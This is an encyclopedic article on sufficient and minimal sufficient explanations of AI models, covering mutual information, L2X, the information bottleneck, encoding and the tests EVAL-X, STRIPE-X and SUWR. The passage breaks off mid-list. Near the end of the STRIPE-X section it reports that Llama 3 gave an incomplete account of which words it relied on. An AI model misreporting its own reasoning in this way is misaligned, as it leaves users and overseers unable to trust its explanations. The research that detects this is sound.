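# Sufficient and minimal sufficient explanations in information-theoretic terms

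## Information, sufficiency and subsets of an input

In information-theoretic terms, a sufficient explanation is a part of an AI model's input that contains all the information the whole input shares with some reference. The reference is whatever the explanation must be informative about, such as the model's output, a label, an internal representation or a set of example inputs. A minimal sufficient explanation also contains as little other information as possible. Both ideas come from mathematical statistics, where they describe summaries of data. Machine learning researchers now apply them to methods that explain a model by identifying pixels in an image, words in a text or columns in a table.

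Suppose an image classifier, a model that assigns labels to pictures, labels a photograph of a dog on a lawn "dog", and an explanation method highlights a region around the animal's head. Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, describe such a highlighted image as a common form of explanation. The region can be considered sufficient if a person who saw only that region could infer the label as well as a person who saw the whole photograph. The whole photograph also meets this criterion, so a useful region should also contain little that is irrelevant to the label, such as the grass. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) builds both requirements into a training objective. A network learns to mask the image so that the masked version carries more information about the label and retains less about the original. Defining this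 objective requires a measure of information.

### The measures of information

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures the information in an event by how surprising the event is. Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, lists five properties this measure should have for an event of probability p: it is never negative, is zero for a certain event, does not fall as events become rarer, varies continuously with p, and adds up over independent events. Only the logarithm of 1/p has all five, up to the choice of base. With base 2 the unit is the bit, so learning that an event with probability 1/8 has occurred gives 3 bits of information.

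**Entropy**, H(X), is the average of this quantity over the values of a random variable X:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a pixel with 256 equally likely brightness values has 8 bits. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty that remains in X once Y is known. If X is a fair bit and Y is a copy of it that has an 11% chance of being wrong, H(X|Y) is about 0.5 bits.

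**Mutual information**, I(X;Y), is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from observing the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

For the noisy copy, the mutual information is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X by as much as knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero only when X and Y are independent.

**Conditional mutual information**, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is the information Y adds about X once Z is known. It can be larger than I(X;Y). In an example from lecture slides by Xie, X and Y are independent fair coins and Z is the number of heads. Then I(X;Y) is 0, but I(X;Y|Z) is 1/2 bit, because half of the time Z equals 1 and either coin then determines the other.

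The **chain rule** splits joint information into successive contributions:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁)

If Y is the number of heads in two tosses of a fair coin, the tosses together carry 1.5 bits about Y. The first toss supplies 0.5 bits and the second adds 1 bit.

By the **data processing inequality**, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Computation on Y therefore cannot add information about X. For example, the noisy copy above carries 0.5 bits about the original, and a copy of that copy, made with the same error rate, carries about 0.29 bits.

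All of these quantities are averages. A single observation can increase uncertainty, even though observations reduce it on average. In Scarlett's example, an event has a 1% chance, and an observation that raises that chance to one half increases the uncertainty from 0.08 bits to 1 bit.

### Sufficient statistics

Ronald Fisher introduced sufficiency in statistics around 1920. A statistician has data X from a distribution with an unknown parameter θ and wants to replace the data with a short summary T(X), called a *statistic*, without losing information about θ. The statistic T is sufficient if the distribution of X given T(X) does not depend on θ, which means that once T(X) is known, the rest of the data provides no further information about θ.

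The data processing inequality turns this into a statement about bits. The statistic depends on θ only through the data, so I(θ;T) ≤ I(θ;X), and T is sufficient exactly when the two sides are equal (for every prior distribution over θ, if θ has no fixed distribution of its own). Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei (2019), in *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning*, give this equivalence and point out its weakness: the full data set counts as a sufficient statistic of itself, though copying everything extracts nothing. Statisticians therefore also ask for minimality. A sufficient statistic is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) describes it as the coarsest sufficient partition of the data, since it groups together as many data values as it can without loss. In information terms, the minimal sufficient statistic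 solves

minimise I(X;T) subject to I(T;θ) = I(X;θ)

Three tosses of a biased coin illustrate the definitions. Suppose the chance of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4, with equal probability. The full sequence of tosses has an entropy of 2.88 bits and carries 0.45 bits of information about the bias. The number of heads, a minimal sufficient statistic, has an entropy of 1.99 bits and carries the same 0.45 bits about the bias. The 0.89-bit difference in entropy comes from the order of the tosses, which is irrelevant to the bias.

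Any two minimal sufficient statistics differ only in how they label the same groups, because each is by definition a function of the other. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) establishes a similar result for representations that retain what the best possible prediction needs, when that prediction is unique. Any two minimal representations of this kind encode the same information, perhaps in different coordinates. Adding an outside variable to one of them leaves it sufficient but no longer minimal.

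### What changes for a subset

A statistic can be any function of the data, but an explanation that highlights part of an input can only keep or drop each feature. In the coin example, one toss carries 0.19 bits of information about the bias and two carry 0.33, while the count carries the full 0.45. The only sufficient subset is therefore the entire sequence, which has an entropy of 2.88 bits, although the count is also sufficient and has an entropy of only 1.99 bits.

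The same gap appears in regression. Sufficient dimension reduction methods replace many predictor variables with a few linear combinations of them, without losing information about the response. *Matching Using Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Causal Inference* (2017) notes that if each combination may involve only one variable, the method becomes ordinary variable selection, and that the number of unrestricted combinations needed never exceeds the number of selected variables. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Multimodal Predictor Objects* (2026) gives an example in which the response depends on the predictors only through the sum X₁ + Z. The sum is minimal sufficient, while a reduction that must keep X₁ and Z separately is also sufficient but retains strictly more information.

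Restricting explanations to subsets of the input makes them easier to understand, because a person can look at a highlighted region directly, whereas a computed statistic may itself need explaining. However, a minimal sufficient subset may contain much more information than a minimal sufficient statistic would.

### The definitions

Let X = (X₁, …, Xₙ) be the input, where each Xᵢ is a feature, and let R be the reference. The feature subset X_S consists of the features whose positions are in the list S. Every quantity below depends on the joint probability distribution of X and R. The list S is the same for all inputs here, but a selector (a rule or network that picks S) can instead choose it separately for each input, as in *Learning to Explain* (2018).

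X_S is a **sufficient explanation** if

I(X_S;R) = I(X;R)

An equivalent condition concerns what the subset leaves out. Because the whole input already includes X_S, the chain rule gives

I(X;R) = I(X_S;R) + I(X;R|X_S)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so I(X_S;R) never exceeds I(X;R), and the two are equal exactly when I(X;R|X_S) = 0. The subset is therefore sufficient if and only if the rest of the input adds no information about the reference given the subset. Otherwise, I(X;R|X_S) is the amount of information about R, in bits, that the subset lacks. By the same argument, enlarging a subset never reduces its information about R, so every subset that contains a sufficient one is itself sufficient.

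*Leveraging Superfluous Information in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) uses the conditional form when the reference is a label and the equality form when it is a second view of the same input, such as an altered copy of an image. *Towards Explanation for Unsupervised Graph-Level Representation Learning* (2022) uses the equality to test sufficiency when explaining models of graphs. *A simple measure of conditional dependence* (2019) calls a subset sufficient if the reference is independent of all the other features given the subset, which is the conditional form stated in terms of probability. Such a subset is also called a *Markov blanket*. For learned representations, *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) also has to assume that a representation contains no information about other variables beyond what its input contains. A fixed subset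 satisfies this automatically because it is part of the input.

Wolf and colleagues call an explanation *valid* if the model's label can be predicted from it, up to a small error, and *complete* if nothing in the input that is independent of the explanation predicts the label well. They proved that validity implies completeness for models with two labels, under a condition on the size of the errors. With equally likely labels, their bound implies that, as the allowed errors shrink to zero, predictions made from anything independent of a valid explanation are wrong at least 41% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing. Unlike a fixed subset of the input, their explanations may also draw on the model's output, so an explanation that merely repeated the label would count as valid.

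### All the shared information, and only the shared information

Sufficiency sets a floor on what a subset must contain and no ceiling. For discrete inputs the ceiling follows from the definition of mutual information. Applying it to X_S and R and rearranging gives

H(X_S) = I(X_S;R) + H(X_S|R)

The total information in a subset is the information it shares with the reference plus H(X_S|R), the uncertainty about the subset that remains once the reference is known. Every sufficient subset shares the same amount of information with the reference, I(X;R), so sufficient subsets can differ in total information only through H(X_S|R). This justifies defining a **minimal sufficient explanation** as a sufficient subset with the smallest H(X_S|R).

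This agrees with the statistician's criterion. The whole input determines X_S, so I(X;X_S) = H(X_S), and minimising the information a subset retains about the input is the same as minimising its entropy or its leftover. The agreement requires discrete features, such as the stored pixels of a digital image. With continuously distributed features, I(X;X_S) is infinite for every non-empty subset, so it cannot be used to rank them.

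The decomposition separates two properties that the phrase "the relevant part" conflates. A sufficient subset contains *all* the shared information. A subset with H(X_S|R) = 0 contains *only* shared information, since the reference determines it. The empty subset trivially has the second property but is useless as an explanation. A subset with both properties is a **shared-only explanation**.

A minimal sufficient explanation always exists when the number of features is finite, because the whole input is sufficient and there are finitely many subsets to compare. A shared-only explanation need not exist. In the example with three coin tosses, the only sufficient subset has a leftover of 2.43 bits. For unrestricted representations, *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) shows that when the label is a function of the input, the minimal sufficient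 representations are exactly the sufficient ones that are independent of the input given the label. They contain no information about the input beyond the label, and the label itself is an obvious candidate. For a subset, the corresponding quantity, I(X;X_S|R), equals H(X_S|R), which may be above zero for every sufficient subset.

Many practical methods relax the constraint. The information bottleneck, which Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei survey, minimises I(X;T) − β I(T;R) over representations T, where the positive weight β sets how much relevance counts relative to brevity. If β is 1 or less, a representation with no information at all is optimal. The solution becomes a minimal sufficient statistic only in the limit of very large β. A mask trained on such a trade-off with a finite β may well drop some relevant bits in order to drop many irrelevant ones, so its training objective alone does not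 guarantee that it is sufficient.

### Three senses of "minimal"

"Minimal" can mean having the smallest leftover, but much of the work on explanations counts features instead. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions. A *cardinally minimal* explanation has the fewest features of any sufficient subset. A *subset-minimal* explanation is a sufficient subset that has no sufficient proper subset. The paper defines sufficiency for a single input. A subset is sufficient if fixing its features at their original values keeps the model's prediction the same, whatever the other features do within a set distance of that input. The distinction between the two kinds of minimality also applies to the information-theoretic definition, because it depends only on which subsets are sufficient.

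Why count features at all? *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) attributes the practice to a "widely held belief" that smaller subsets are easier to interpret because they contain less information. The belief is sound if features carry similar amounts of information, and it can fail badly if they do not. Suppose the reference consists of two independent fair bits, U and V, which together identify one of four breeds of dog. The input has four features:

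- A is an eight-bit colour code in which two bits are U and V and six are noise.
- B is an eight-bit code in which one bit is U and seven are noise.
- C is U alone.
- D is V alone.

All the noise bits are fair and independent. Three of the sufficient subsets compare as follows.

| Subset | Number of features | H(X_S), bits | Leftover H(X_S\|R), bits | Minimal in which sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
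| {A} | 1 | 8 | 6 | Fewest features; no removable feature |
| {C, D} | 2 | 2 | 0 | Least information; no removable feature |
| {B, D} | 2 | 9 | 7 | No removable feature only |

The explanation with the fewest features has four times the entropy of the one with the least information. {B, D} has more features and higher entropy than {A}, but removing either of its features makes it insufficient.

The usual search procedure can return any of the three subsets, depending on the order in which it checks the features. Bassan and colleagues describe a greedy algorithm that starts from the whole input and checks each feature in turn, removing it if the remaining features are still sufficient. One pass produces a subset from which no feature can be removed without losing sufficiency. Here, the order A, B, C, D ends at {C, D}, the order A, C, B, D ends at {B, D}, and the order D, C, B, A ends at {A}.

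These senses of "minimal" partly overlap. A sufficient subset with the fewest features never has a removable one, since removing it would give a smaller sufficient subset. A sufficient subset with the least information can have a removable feature if that feature duplicates others and so adds no bits. Removing such features one at a time keeps the subset sufficient and its information unchanged, so at least one sufficient subset always has both the least information and no removable feature.

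Subset-minimal explanations are common largely because they take less computation to find. The greedy pass needs one sufficiency check per feature, whereas finding the fewest features can take exponentially many checks. For neural networks, each check is itself NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Bassan and colleagues found an exception in neural additive models, whose output is a sum of small networks that each read one feature. Their algorithm ranks the features by how far each could push the output towards a different prediction, then finds the smallest sufficient set by a binary search that needs only logarithmically many checks. A guarantee that a set is sufficient does not guarantee that it is small. *A simple measure of conditional dependence* proves, under stated assumptions, that its selection method FOCI returns a sufficient subset with high probability, but cautions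 that the theorem does not ensure a small one.

### A four-bit example

A toy "photograph" with four binary features illustrates the definitions. X₁ marks whether the object is present. X₂ always equals X₁, like a second patch of the same object. X₃ describes the background, a nuisance feature (one irrelevant to the question asked), and X₄ describes an unrelated detail. X₁, X₃ and X₄ are mutually independent fair bits, so the input's total entropy is 3 bits. The reference is R = X₁, so the whole input shares I(X;R) = 1 bit with it.

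| Subset S | I(X_S;R) | H(X_S\|R) | H(X_S) | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| {1} | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| {2} | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| {3} | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| {3, 4} | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| {2, 4} | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes |

A subset is sufficient if it contains X₁ or X₂, as 12 of the 16 possible subsets do. Which of these are minimal depends on the definition. If minimal means having the least information, the minimal subsets are {1}, {2} and {1, 2}. All three have a leftover of zero, so they are also shared-only explanations. If minimal means having the fewest features, or having no removable feature, only {1} and {2} qualify. The information-theoretic definition also includes {1, 2} because the duplicate feature, though removable, adds no bits.

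{1} and {2} are both minimal in every sense, so a minimal answer need not be unique. They are the same statistic, since each is a function of the other, but they are different explanations because they refer to different places in the picture.

The background is easy to exclude here because it is independent of the object. Suppose instead that X₃ matches X₁ in 89% of photographs, as grass might accompany dogs. The subset {3} then carries about 0.5 bits about the reference, but is still not sufficient. Adding X₃ to {1} now gives a leftover of 0.5 bits instead of 1, so the penalty for including a background shrinks as the background tracks the object more closely.

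## The view that an explanation keeps what the input says about the model's output

Someone who asks why an image classifier labelled a photograph "dog" wants the label explained, so the model's output, Y, is the most direct reference for judging whether an explanation is sufficient. For a deterministic classifier, I(X;Y) equals H(Y), so a sufficient subset of the input leaves no doubt about the label.

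This choice makes examples of Y plentiful and free of labelling errors, because anyone with access to the model can run it on as many unlabelled inputs as they like. Nobody has to mark the relevant pixels by hand either, which matters most when people are wrong about what a model uses. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, cite research in which explanations of this kind showed that models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays can rely on signals unrelated to physiology, which a radiologist's outline of the lungs could not have revealed.

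The same paper distinguishes explaining a model from explaining data. Both use inputs from the data, but the labels are the model's outputs in the first case and the recorded labels in the second. The definition of sufficiency is the same, but the joint distribution of X and Y differs, so the sufficient subsets can differ too.

### Training a selector

*Learning to Explain* introduced L2X, which turned this view into a training procedure. The user sets a number k, and a selector network picks k features for each input to maximise I(X_S;Y). The limit k keeps the explanation short, but even the most informative subset of k features may not be sufficient.

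The best selector has a simple description in terms of message length. Suppose a sender must transmit the model's output to a receiver who knows only the selected features. An output to which the receiver assigns probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits. According to the paper's main theorem, the optimal selector picks, for each input x, the subset of k features that minimises the expected cost:

E[ log₂ (1/P(Y|x_S)) | x ]

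For example, suppose the model gives a photograph a 90% probability of "dog". One region on its own implies 80%, and another implies 50%. The message takes 0.52 bits on average if the receiver knows the first region and 1 bit if they know the second, so the selector picks the first. A receiver who saw the whole photograph would still need 0.47 bits, because the model is unsure. The first region therefore requires only 0.05 bits more than the whole photograph.

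The probabilities P(Y|x_S) are usually unknown, so L2X trains a second network, the predictor, to approximate them with a distribution Q. This gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(X_S;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[ log₂ Q(Y|X_S) ]

The two sides are equal only if Q matches the true probabilities, so a poorly trained predictor understates the information. H(Y) does not depend on the selector, so training only has to maximise the last term. The same predictor is used for every subset, and it receives the input with the unselected features set to zero. Training a separate predictor for each subset would be impractical, since there are 211,876 ways to choose just 4 patches from an image of 49.

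Gradient descent cannot directly handle the discrete step of choosing features. The selector therefore assigns a weight to every feature, and during training L2X replaces each choice with a smooth random approximation, called a Concrete or Gumbel-softmax sample. To draw a sample, L2X adds noise to the logarithms of the weights and rescales them so that one feature gets nearly all the weight. It draws k samples, takes each feature's largest value across them and multiplies the input by the result. Gradient descent can then train the selector and the predictor together. After training, the explanation consists of the k features with the largest weights, and computing it takes one pass through the selector. The popular methods LIME and Kernel SHAP, which approximate a model locally by a sum of feature effects, need thousands of runs of the model for each input.

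### How well L2X finds known features

*Learning to Explain* tests the method on four synthetic datasets in which the relevant features are known. In one, the label depends on the product of two features. Neither feature alone gives any information about the label, so a method that measured each feature's information separately would miss both. Two other datasets have four relevant features. In the fourth, one feature determines which of two groups of four features is relevant, so each input has five relevant features, that one plus the four in the group.

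The measure was the median rank of the relevant features over 10,000 inputs. A perfect method would score 1.5 with two relevant features, 2.5 with four and 3 with five. L2X did better than all five other methods on the switching dataset and on one of the four-feature datasets. It tied with the best other method on the product dataset, and every method was close to perfect on the remaining dataset.

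*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports results for L2X on three similar switching datasets with 11 features each. L2X found 79% to 81% of the relevant features, and 19% to 22% of the features it selected were irrelevant. The feature that controls the switch is relevant to every input, but L2X selected it for only 24%, 31% and 62% of inputs in the three datasets.

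The relevant features in real data aren't known, so *Learning to Explain* checks whether the selected part leads to the same prediction as the whole input. For film reviews, L2X selected ten words from each review. With all the other words blanked out, the original model made the same prediction as on the full review about 91% of the time. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the model on 84.4% of reviews, compared with 83.3% for people who read the whole text. For images of the digits 3 and 8, keeping four of the 49 patches preserved the model's prediction 95.8% of the time.

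### Putting a price on information

A fixed k treats every feature as equally costly, though some carry far more information than others. The information bottleneck instead charges for the information itself. Applied to subsets, it maximises

I(X_S;Y) − β I(X_S;X)

Here β is the penalty per retained bit, and it equals the reciprocal of the weight in the earlier formula for representations. For a fixed subset of discrete features, adding a feature improves the objective only if the information it adds about the output exceeds β times the entropy it adds.

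This rule can exclude a feature that sufficiency requires. Suppose the output is one of four equally likely breeds, identified by two independent fair bits. The dog's ears show only the first bit, while its coat shows the second bit and seven bits of irrelevant detail.

| Subset | I(X_S;Y) | H(X_S) | Score at β = 0.05 | Score at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ears | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
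| Coat | 1 | 8 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| Ears and coat | 2 | 9 | 1.55 | −0.25 |

Only the ears and coat together are sufficient. They are the best subset when β is below 1/8, because adding the coat gives one more useful bit but requires keeping eight more bits. Between 1/8 and 1, the best subset is the ears alone, which keep only half the information about the breed. Above 1, the best subset is empty.

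With finitely many discrete features, some positive β always makes the highest-scoring subset a minimal sufficient explanation. Let δ be the smallest amount of information about Y that any insufficient subset lacks. If β is below δ/H(X), every sufficient subset scores higher than every insufficient one, and among the sufficient subsets, the penalty makes the one with the least entropy score highest. But δ is generally unknown, and it may be tiny if some feature matters only in rare cases.

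### Forecasts and known context

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, extend the bottleneck to forecasts of several related time series, such as the load and oil temperature of an electricity transformer. Much of such a forecast follows from regularities that a user already knows, like the daily cycle. Their model, IB-Forecast, sets this context aside and explains only the rest:

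1. It removes each series' average level and scale, then subtracts a learned seasonal cycle. What remains is the deviation from the usual pattern.
2. It cuts the deviations into patches of 12 time steps, and a gate network opens or closes each patch.
3. It forecasts the future deviations from the open patches, with the closed ones set to zero.
4. It adds back the cycle, level and scale.

Closing a patch means assuming that the series followed its usual pattern there. The explanation E is the list of open patches and their contents. The reference is the actual future rather than the model's output, but E also describes what the model used, because the model computes its forecast from only E and the context.

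A theorem in the paper gives the reason for setting the context aside. Let C be the context and Δ the deviations. The theorem assumes that the input window and its timestamp determine C, that Δ and the window determine each other once C is known (and likewise for the future), and that E depends only on Δ, C and independent noise. Then the information in an explanation splits into two parts:

I(X;E) = I(C;E) + I(Δ;E|C)

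The first part is what the explanation repeats about the context. Suppose the explanation is nearly sufficient without any help from the context, so that I(E;Y) is within ε bits of I(X;Y). Then

I(C;E) ≥ I(C;Y) − ε

The explanation must carry at least as many bits about the context as the context provides about the future, minus ε. This follows from the chain rule. Given the context, the explanation cannot provide more information about the future than the deviations do, so the rest of its information about the future must come from the context.

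Suppose the context takes one of eight equally likely values, the deviation is an independent fair bit, and the future consists of both. A sufficient explanation then needs four bits, three of which repeat the context. If the user already has the context, one bit is enough. This result holds however the explanation is built, provided the user actually knows the context. Training only approximates this ideal. The deviations are continuous numbers, so an open patch carries infinitely many bits, and IB-Forecast penalises the probability of opening a gate instead of the information itself.

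In tests on hourly transformer, 15-minute transformer and weather data, the model opened 14%, 17% and 20% of the patches. At the budgets used in the main experiments, its squared error was at most 3.5% higher than with the full input. When Zheng and colleagues reset all the closed patches to the usual pattern and ran the model again, the forecast moved 7% to 13% as far as it did when they reset everything. When they dropped the term that limits how many gates open, every gate opened and the explanation scored a perfect 1.0 for fidelity. They call this score vacuous because an explanation that includes the whole input leaves nothing out.

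The forecasting step treats closed patches as zeros, so resetting them would change nothing if the same gates stayed open. The shift of 7% to 13% therefore suggests that closed patches influence which gates open. More generally, the pattern of open gates can carry information about the closed patches, because the gate network reads the patches before it closes any of them.

### When the choice of features reveals the output

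Researchers call this *encoding*. It can happen whenever the selector chooses S separately for each input. In a minimal example, X₁, X₂ and X₃ are independent fair bits and the output is Y = X₃. The selector shows position 1 when Y = 0 and position 2 when Y = 1.

The values shown say nothing about the output, since I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y) are both zero. Yet anyone who knows the rule can read the output from the position alone. The chain rule separates the two sources:

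I(S,X_S;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(X_S;Y|S) = 1 + 0 = 1 bit

The whole input also carries 1 bit about Y, so the explanation counts as sufficient if the position is part of what it shows, even though it never shows X₃, the only feature the model uses.

Requiring minimality does not solve the problem. It helps in this example because the encoded explanation has 2 bits of entropy, while showing X₃ would take only 1. But if positions 1 and 2 were background pixels that are always black, the encoded explanation would have 1 bit of entropy, all of it about the output, and would meet even the definition of a shared-only explanation. An explanation of a handwritten digit that did not encode the output would include details of the handwriting and so contain more information. A penalty on information can therefore favour encoding.

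Jethani and colleagues proved that L2X-style training rewards this. When the selector and the predictor learn together, the predictor can learn to translate the positions of selected features into labels. If the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and the objective penalises each selected feature, then the optimal selector picks at most one feature per input. It computes the label from the full input and encodes it in the position of the selected feature. A second result concerns switching features like the ones L2X often missed. If the label depends on a different group of features for each setting of the switch, the selected group already reveals the setting, so the optimal selector leaves the switch out.

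The effect also appears in practice. On images of all ten handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel, while a model that saw the full image reached 97.8%. The original tests of L2X were less exposed to this problem because they used the original model and human readers to judge the selected parts. Neither had learned alongside the selector, so they could not have learned its code.

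### Testing for encoding

Jethani and colleagues propose judging a selection with a predictor that has never seen the selector's choices. Their test, EVAL-X, trains a predictor on random subsets of the features, keeping each feature with probability one half regardless of the input. The positions of the kept features then carry no information about the label, so the predictor has to rely on their values. Under EVAL-X, the accuracy of predictions from the single pixels that L2X selects fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

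REAL-X, the accompanying explanation method, trains its selector against a predictor of the same kind. It scored 86.7% under EVAL-X on the digits and always selected the switching feature in the synthetic datasets. Two radiologists ranked explanations from four methods for 50 chest X-rays, judging whether each showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and L2X's was 3.57.

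EVAL-X detects encoding but does not define it. Puli and colleagues define a selector as encoding if, for some explanations it gives, its choice of positions is informative about the output even after one knows the values there. In the three-bit example, knowing X₁ leaves the probability of Y = 0 at one half, but knowing that the selector chose position 1 raises it to one. A selector that always shows the same positions cannot encode, because its choice is never informative. If a selector does not encode, the visible values predict the output as well as its explanations do.

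With this definition, they proved what each test can detect. They call a test a *weak detector* if no encoding selector can achieve the test's best score, and a *strong detector* if every non-encoding selector scores higher than every encoding one.

| Test | How it scores an explanation | Weak detector | Strong detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | How badly a retrained model predicts once the selected features are masked | No | No |
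| FRESH | The same, with the selected features removed | No | No |
| EVAL-X | How well the selected values predict the output | Yes | No |
| STRIPE-X | EVAL-X minus a penalty for encoding | Yes | Yes, with a large enough penalty |

Another three-bit example shows why EVAL-X is only a weak detector. Y copies X₁ with 90% reliability if X₃ = 1, and copies X₂ with 90% reliability if X₃ = 0. A selector looks at X₃ and shows whichever of the other two bits matters. This is encoding, because the choice reveals X₃, which determines how reliable the visible bit is. Under EVAL-X, the average message length is 0.64 bits for this selector and 1 bit for a non-encoding selector that always shows X₃, so the encoding selector scores better. The shortest possible average, 0.47 bits, requires showing both X₃ and the relevant bit, which a limit of one feature rules out.

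Such limits are common because people want short explanations. When Puli and colleagues restricted REAL-X to one feature in a simulation like this, its explanations left out the switch on at least 80% of inputs. In a test with images of cats and dogs, where the colour of one patch determined which animal picture set the label, its explanations left out that patch on every image.

STRIPE-X adds a direct measurement of encoding. For each explanation, it estimates the mutual information between the output and whether that selection was made, given the visible values, and it subtracts a multiple of the average from the score. The average is 1 bit in the first three-bit example and about 0.15 bits in the second. In theory, a score below −H(Y) indicates encoding, because a selector that doesn't encode can't score that low. However, a selector that encodes only slightly needs a larger multiple to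 push its score below that threshold. Puli and colleagues used a multiple of 20 throughout, which was enough to expose all the encoding selectors they had built. Both parts of the score are also estimated with trained models, whose errors can hide encoding or create a false alarm.

They found encoding even where no selector had been trained. They asked the 2024 language model Llama 3 to judge short reviews and list every word it had relied on. Each review gave one adjective for the writer's day and one for the film, and some ended with an instruction to reverse the two. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which one applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, below the threshold of −0.69 (both in natural-log units).

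### Selectors that cannot encode

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, rule out encoding in advance rather than testing for it afterwards. They prove that a selection reveals nothing extra about the label or the hidden features if and only if its probability depends only on the values it shows.

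Their method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), meets this condition by revealing features in stages. It starts with nothing visible, so its first choice cannot depend on the input. At each later stage it either stops or reveals more features, based only on those already revealed, and it never hides a feature again. In the second three-bit example, SUWR could first reveal the switch, X₃, and then the bit that X₃ makes relevant. It could not use X₃ to choose between the other two bits without including X₃ in the explanation.

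The guarantee makes explanations longer. In an example from the paper, the label is the sum of two independent bits. A selector that encodes information in its choice of features can convey the sum perfectly while showing 0.75 features on average, whereas one that doesn't has to show both. The increase could be larger for photographs, where the dog may be anywhere. SUWR has to reveal patches until it finds the dog, and every patch it reveals stays in the explanation.

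Whether all of this is necessary depends on what counts as encoding. Oosterhuis and colleagues set a stricter condition than Puli and colleagues. For example, if a selector chooses between two features according to a third that is pure noise, its choice reveals something about the hidden noise but nothing about the output. Oosterhuis and colleagues reject such a selector, while Puli and colleagues accept it. The weaker condition is enough if the aim is only to keep the input's information about the output. The stricter one also ensures that a user who sees the explanation learns nothing about the hidden features beyond what the visible ones imply.

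## The view that an explanation keeps what the input shares with reference examples

An encoder trained without labels turns each photograph into a representation, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers that other programs use to search, group or classify photographs. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) describe why most explanation methods are hard to apply to such a model. These methods attribute a single output number to the features of the input. With a classifier, the user picks the score of a class such as "dog", but the components of a representation have no meaning that the user knows, so there is no obvious number to pick.

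Example inputs can supply the missing meaning. For instance, a user can ask which part of a photograph makes its representation resemble those of a set of dog photographs. The dog photographs are then the reference, and a good explanation keeps what the input shares with them.

### Comparing an input with itself

Crabbé and van der Schaar start with a simpler comparison, between the input and altered versions of itself. Their label-free feature importance attributes the number

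g(x̃) = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩

Here f is the encoder, x is the input to explain, and x̃ is a copy of x that the attribution method may alter. The brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two vectors component by component and adds up the results. Suppose f(x) is (3, 1), so that its inner product with itself is 10. Masking the dog's head changes the representation to (1, 1) and lowers the inner product to 4. Masking the grass changes it to (3, 0) and lowers the inner product to 9. These drops give the head an importance of 6 and the grass an importance of 1.

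The formula adapts a calculation for classifiers, which averages each feature's importance across the classes, weighted by the probability of each class. Here the weights are the components of the representation instead of the probabilities, so strongly active components count for more. Most attribution methods are linear, meaning that a feature's score for a sum of functions is the sum of its scores for the individual functions. Running such a method once on g gives the same result as running it separately for every component. If the method's scores normally add up to the model's output minus a baseline, the label-free scores add up to the squared length of the representation minus a baseline.

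Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the scores on encoders of handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small colour photographs. They masked the most important features and measured how far the representation moved. It moved much further than when they masked random features, and the first few pixels had the largest effect. Integrated gradients gave the best results. This method moves the input gradually from a baseline to its actual values and adds up each feature's effect along the way.

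They also compared encoders trained on the same digits for different purposes. The importance maps of encoders trained to reconstruct, clean up or complete the digits correlated at only 0.31 to 0.39 with one another, and at 0.32 to 0.44 with a classifier's map. This kind of explanation therefore depends heavily on the encoder, even when the input is the same.

The reference here is the representation Z = f(X). A deterministic encoder has I(X;Z) = H(Z), so a subset of the input is sufficient only if it determines the entire representation. If the encoder records the colour of a lawn, the explanation has to include some of the lawn. In *Finding NEM-U*, Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024) train a network to mask as much of an image as possible while keeping the representation close to the original. For one photograph of animals, the mask for a model trained with labels kept the ears and face.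 The masks for SwAV and SimCLR, two encoders trained without labels, also kept parts of the background.

That answer correctly describes what the encoder retained, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what makes this a picture of a dog to the encoder. A reference set is a way to ask that narrower question.

### A reference corpus and a foil set

Contrastive corpus attribution, or COCOA, compares the input with two sets of examples. It has five steps:

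1. The user chooses the input to explain, such as the photograph of a dog on a lawn.
2. The user collects a reference corpus C of examples that share the content of interest, such as other photographs of dogs.
3. The user collects a foil set F of examples that lack this content, such as photographs of other subjects.
4. COCOA computes the input's average similarity to the corpus and subtracts its average similarity to the foil set.
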